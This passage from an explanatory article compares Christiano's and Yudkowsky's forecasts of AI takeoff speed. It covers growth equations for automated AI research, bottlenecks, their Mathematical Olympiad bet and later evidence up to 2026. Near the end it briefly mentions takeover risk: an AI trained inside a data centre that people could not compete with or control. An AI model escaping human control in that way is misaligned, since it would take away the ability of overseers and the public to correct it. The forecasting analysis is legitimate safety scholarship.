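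### Growth models of AI research

Davidson tried to quantify the gradual view in a model that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, published in 2023. The model tracks the "effective compute" of the largest AI training run, meaning its computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. The model simulates how long that increase would take as investment rises and AI automates more of the research.

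*The AI explosion might never happen*, whose author expects a slower takeoff, reports a median answer of about three years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson also estimated how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of AI research to automating all of it. He gave about a 10% chance that this takes less than a year, 30% less than three years and 70% less than ten.

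Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* compares successive doublings of world output. In 2017 Christiano guessed that each would take about half as long as the one before, as in the 12-6-3 example. Davidson expected a couple of doublings to take only a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and later ones slightly more than half. Although his model is built on gradual automation, he gave a probability of more than 20% that one doubling would take less than an eighth as long as the one before. That would be a sharper acceleration than any since 1100 in his historical data, where no doubling took less than about a third as long as the one before.

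More recent models ask whether better software can drive an explosion while the supply of chips stays fixed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out one by Davidson and colleagues from 2026, which starts from a standard equation in the economics of research:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ*, at most 1, allows for duplicated work. When *λ* = 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI can do research as well as people, *L* is the available computing power *C* multiplied by *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this gives:

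d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

With *C* fixed, growth accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, meaning that the larger research staff more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. If *λ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 81% as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, the whole infinite series takes a little over five years. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. Real measurements are rough, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that they can't show whether growth will speed up or slow down when *λ* and *β* are close.

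The equation also supports Christiano's case. Because *λ* is at most 1 and *β* is above 0, each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before. An explosion of this kind therefore always counts as gradual under his factor-of-four test, if the test is applied to software efficiency. A discontinuity has to come from something outside the equation, such as a sudden rise in productivity or in the number of researchers.

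The number of researchers could rise suddenly, because training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it. One of Davidson's worked examples starts with about 20,000 human researchers. A developer that had just trained the first human-level AI could use a tenth of the same computing power to run 100 million copies of it as software researchers. These copies could double software efficiency within weeks, even if improvements had become a hundred times harder to find. Christiano would answer that slightly weaker AI could also run in millions of copies and would already have done much of the research.

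These models measure efficiency and leave out gains in intelligence, so they may understate what AI can achieve. They also treat improvement as continuous, although each new system takes time to build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time each feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Eth and Davidson (2025) considered AI that keeps shortening its own training time, but such gains would presumably reach a limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a plausible path in which growth speeds up as AI replaces people, settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually levels off. This takeoff would be continuous but not necessarily safe, because even a tenfold speedup in AI research would bring a decade of progress each year.

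### Bottlenecks

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that progress won't accelerate for long. He agrees that AI is automating much of the engineering and will soon automate basic model research. But AI agents are best at optimizing a single measure, such as a model's error on a test, while leading researchers have to make many ideas work together without damaging the model elsewhere. He estimates that the last 1–3% of performance accounts for more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour. Similar agents tend to propose similar solutions. One researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, but few could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. People also still decide who gets computing power worth billions of dollars. Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

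The need for experiments also limits how fast AI can improve itself. If most improvements need long training runs or new chips, the first few thousand AI researchers may do everything that can be done without them, and the rest will have to wait for the runs to finish or the chips to arrive. Davidson's model includes such bottlenecks, and he based their strength on comparable parts of the economy. But in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, he argued that many improvements made after pretraining don't need large experiments and depend mainly on researchers thinking of new tricks.

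The best current case for a gradual takeoff combines these bottlenecks with the crossover argument. AI already does part of the research, important feedback loops still take months, and each remaining obstacle slows the next acceleration. Lambert's argument gives less support to the forecast that acceleration will stay modest, because AI may also learn to coordinate other agents and choose experiments.

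The best case for a sudden takeoff uses the same bottlenecks. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design which says that the part of a task that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. Suppose AI does its share of research 100 times as fast as people do:

| Share of research that AI does | Overall speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
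| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Removing people from the last tenth of the work would make research about eleven times faster. If AI takes over that tenth gradually, over several years, the result is the takeoff Christiano expects, but if one new system can suddenly do all of it, the result is much closer to what Yudkowsky expects. Christiano thinks that by the time people leave a process entirely, they will be improving its results only modestly and will no longer be slowing it down. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly described how cars replaced horses, or how humans stopped mattering in Go.

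In reply to a question from Yudkowsky, Christiano granted that his prediction of a gradual speed-up would be wrong if human gatekeepers held up the whole field. He thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI for AI research, or can't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. The AI would have kept improving in the meantime, so its full effect on research would arrive at once.

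*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists bans on some kinds of self-improvement, enforced pauses and limits on monthly capability gains among the possible responses to the risks. A ban on using AI in AI research could create the conditions for Christiano's exception if other work kept making AI more capable and governments then lifted the ban all at once. Limiting capability itself or lifting restrictions in stages would avoid much of this build-up.

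## What each side predicted, and what has happened

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of late 2021 looking for events that would test their views well before superintelligence. They agreed on only one, an AI result at a mathematics competition for school students. Christiano also made several other forecasts, some in passing, that people can now begin to check.

### Why they found so little to bet on

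Christiano offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI, science or technology, but he and Yudkowsky both expected the near future to follow existing trends. In a discussion he published with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky imagined them trying to negotiate a bet. He would point out that AI was taking less and less time to get from human level to far above it. Christiano would say that he expected this trend to continue too, and they would have nothing to bet on.

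Yudkowsky's most distinctive forecast was that life would go on more or less normally until a sudden catastrophe. Christiano told him that this meant Yudkowsky couldn't win a bet "until doom". They considered betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before the catastrophe. Christiano thought it very likely would. Yudkowsky said his own model allowed such growth, but that it would look much more like Christiano's model.

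Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives the terms of their one bet. In the comments, Yudkowsky listed three other events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than under his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years, and someone spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought $10 trillion training runs would come only after people had faced the main danger from AI. Even the growth bet was awkward, because Yudkowsky could hardly win it before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

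Each also objected to how the other claimed credit. Yudkowsky had written that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 surprised the kind of people who were persuaded by essays like *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano replied that anyone who wants credit for being right has to say beforehand what he expects. If the two made the same forecasts for the next five years, he argued, Yudkowsky couldn't later cite those years as evidence for his view.

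Yudkowsky answered that being unsurprised by GPT-3 afterwards wasn't enough either. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, for clearly predicting it, and he wanted Christiano to publish a five-year forecast even if nobody disputed it. He also found Christiano's view hard to pin down. In their exchange about EfficientZero, he complained that whenever he proposed a test, he heard that the present was too unlike the conditions Christiano had in mind.

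Christiano's preferred solution was to make many small bets. In one example, he gives each of eight surprising events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. If none of them happens, that result was about twice as likely on Christiano's numbers as on Yudkowsky's, since (0.96/0.88)⁸ ≈ 2. If exactly one happens, that result was about 1.6 times as likely on Yudkowsky's numbers. Uneventful years are therefore evidence for Christiano, but each uneventful result is such weak evidence that people tend to ignore it and remember the surprises.

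### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, and a gold medal usually requires solving about five. In November 2021 Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all if AI reached gold-medal level in 2024. Christiano put the chance at about 1% for 2024 and under 4% by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance by 2025 at at least 16%, and the forecast on the site Metaculus was about 8%.

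Christiano then looked at past contests and noticed that four solved problems were sometimes enough for gold, and that some types of problem would be easy for machines. He raised his forecast to 8% for an AI winning gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of them.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. OpenAI said its model had two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reviewed the solutions using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rates an easy problem about 5 and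 a "brutal" one 50.

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with long algebra in place of one geometric insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by laborious calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved in the way most people would |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved in the way most people would |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved in the way most people would |
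| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved; neither model found the right answer |

Yudkowsky's forecast for the gold medal was therefore the better one. Christiano noted on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the two men had never settled whether the deadline was the July contest or the end of the year, but a gold in July met both. Problem 6 counted as the hardest under Christiano's rules, so the event he had put at 4% didn't happen. It would have happened a year later, since the news agency AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had achieved perfect scores. Only seven of that year's 666 human contestants did so.

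Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky's view of this subject a weight of about 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour.

The bet's outcome is very weak evidence about self-improvement. Christiano pointed out beforehand that he had never worked on theorem proving and that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had been working on the problem, so the bet didn't test whether progress is smooth in fields where many people work.

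He nevertheless planned to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won gold. That update implies a gold medal was slightly more than twice as likely if a hard takeoff was coming than if it wasn't, a ratio that now looks too high. Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024. By May 2025 another Google model had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30 for difficulty, which was harder than any of the five problems that earned gold in July. AI improved at mathematics much faster than Christiano had expected in 2021, but in steps that people could follow.

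### Coding assistants and chips

Christiano also suggested to Yudkowsky, as a rough guess, that the value of Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, might quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if nearly every programmer adopted it within two. He might have agreed to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's forecast.

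Christiano's curve has revenue doubling each year, so a product that earned less than $10 million in 2021 would earn less than $320 million in 2026. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding assistant, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its public release. In February 2026 the company reported annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion, about eight times the curve's upper limit for 2026.

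Christiano was badly wrong about the growth rate, but it is less clear that he was wrong about continuity. Programmers had been paying for weaker assistants for years, and he had warned that revenue might rise in steps because companies choose when to release a product. Yudkowsky also worried about using revenue as a measure, because competition can keep earnings far below the value a technology produces.

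Another of Christiano's forecasts also failed, and it bears more directly on takeoff. Yudkowsky remarked that Nvidia's dominance in AI chips did not seem to fit the competitive world Christiano described. Christiano estimated that Nvidia was selling its chips at ten times their cost, and he expected rivals such as Google to erode that markup. He predicted that Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI, and offered to use the chipmaker TSMC for comparison. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, about nine times its value when they spoke, while TSMC's value had risen much less. Share prices are noisy, as Yudkowsky said at the time. But Christiano also relies on competition to stop any one AI developer from getting far ahead, and Nvidia kept its lead for years while the rewards for catching up became enormous.

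### How much faster AI research has become

In his 2022 reply to Soares, Christiano made forecasts for the next five years, so not all of them are due yet. He expected AI to do AI research under human oversight and much as people do, by writing code and trying many small improvements. He thought the most powerful systems would come from large laboratories with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. He also thought a single new idea might cut the computing power needed for an impressive result by a factor of two or perhaps ten, but not a hundred.

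The first two of these look right so far. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September, OpenAI said its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

These developments favour Christiano over Yudkowsky on one point. In 2021 Yudkowsky said, tentatively, that AI doing all of the AI research sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world, and so would never happen. Christiano answered that AI would gradually automate the research before then. AI now does a substantial part of the research at one leading company, while most of the economy works much as it did before. But nobody has automated all of the research yet, so Yudkowsky's claim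 about full automation remains untested.

The rise from 1% to 26% was very steep, but it doesn't show a jump in ability. A task counts only once AI can do it with little supervision, so a steady gain in reliability can add many tasks to the count within a few months.

This share also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. Suppose AI completed its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. Research would then run 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with the work that people supervise closely, or lower, if some of what AI does is work that nobody would otherwise have done. The share of code that AI writes is an even worse measure of the speedup. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for the computing power to run them.

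Some people have claimed much larger gains. One claim is that Anthropic's Mythos model made the company's employees four times as productive. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a response from someone who would "radically shorten" their timelines if that were true. Even then, research would probably be less than four times as fast, because some of the extra work would be duplicated.

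Christiano's most precise forecast from 2022 was that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a median of about $1 trillion. If the claim about Mythos were correct, AI might already have reached that point. Anthropic's total annualised revenue was $14 billion in February 2026, far below Christiano's range. But it had been growing about tenfold a year, and AI may be worth much more to customers than they pay for it, so the forecast could still turn out either way.

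### Whether the trend has broken

Broad measures of AI ability have risen faster in recent years. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose by about 8 points a year until 2024, and Epoch AI's data show it rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* described as above the trend, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days.

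The previous record was 169. At 14 points a year, a gain of five points equals about four months of progress, before subtracting the time between the two releases. AI Impacts counted a jump as a discontinuity only if it equaled at least ten years of progress.

Measurements by the evaluation group METR show a similar pattern. METR estimates the length of the longest tasks that AI completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. A later METR report led many people to revise their timelines in November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

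On Christiano's view, the index should rise faster and faster without a sudden jump, as AI speeds up research more and more. The index did start rising faster in 2024, but AI could do very little research on its own then. A more likely cause is that companies had begun to spend heavily on new training methods, after spending little on them before. So the faster rise is not yet good evidence of self-improvement, gradual or sudden.

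Yudkowsky's view also allows for such a line. In November 2021 he contrasted two pictures of how takeoff might begin. In one, someone turns up a dial by 50% each year and everything happens 50% faster. In the other, which he preferred, someone adds a missing gear, and the machine may move slowly at first, with people still pushing it, before it picks up speed on its own. Several years of smooth progress are some evidence for the first picture, but they can't rule out that someone will add a missing gear later.

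Scores can also improve smoothly while what AI is useful for changes suddenly. Gwern Branwen made this argument about GPT-3, whose accuracy at predicting text was close to the existing trend. People who followed that trend hadn't used it to forecast that the model would learn new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. Christiano replied that he was happy to forecast revenue, jobs or performance on particular tasks instead. That is a fair answer, although such forecasts can be far off, as his guess about Codex was.

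### World output and the two men's latest views

Economic growth so far provides little evidence for either position. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast that world output would grow by 3.1% in 2026. At that rate, output doubles in about 23 years, whereas the four-year doubling in Christiano's test requires growth of about 19% a year. Growth has not reached 10% in any year either. Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until the end, so ordinary growth is equally consistent with his view and the early part of Christiano's.

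Yudkowsky's position had changed little by August 2025. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, still predicted that AI with human-level generality would lead quickly to superintelligence. It cited Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Yudkowsky and his co-authors would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if it took two decades.

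Christiano has changed his mind much more, at least about dates. When he set out the Olympiad bet, he gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. By November 2026 he had given a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano also told Patel that people might have very little chance of competing with or controlling an AI that had trained entirely inside a data centre. Such an AI is closer to the "weird powerful prototype" he had rejected in 2021, although he now expects AI to do much of the research that leads up to it.

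Under this new forecast, Christiano's prediction could also fail the test he set in 2018. If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027, the world economy would not have had time for a four-year doubling first. His prediction would then hold only if output took several years to respond. If output doubled within a year instead, he would be wrong by that test, even if AI's abilities had improved continuously.
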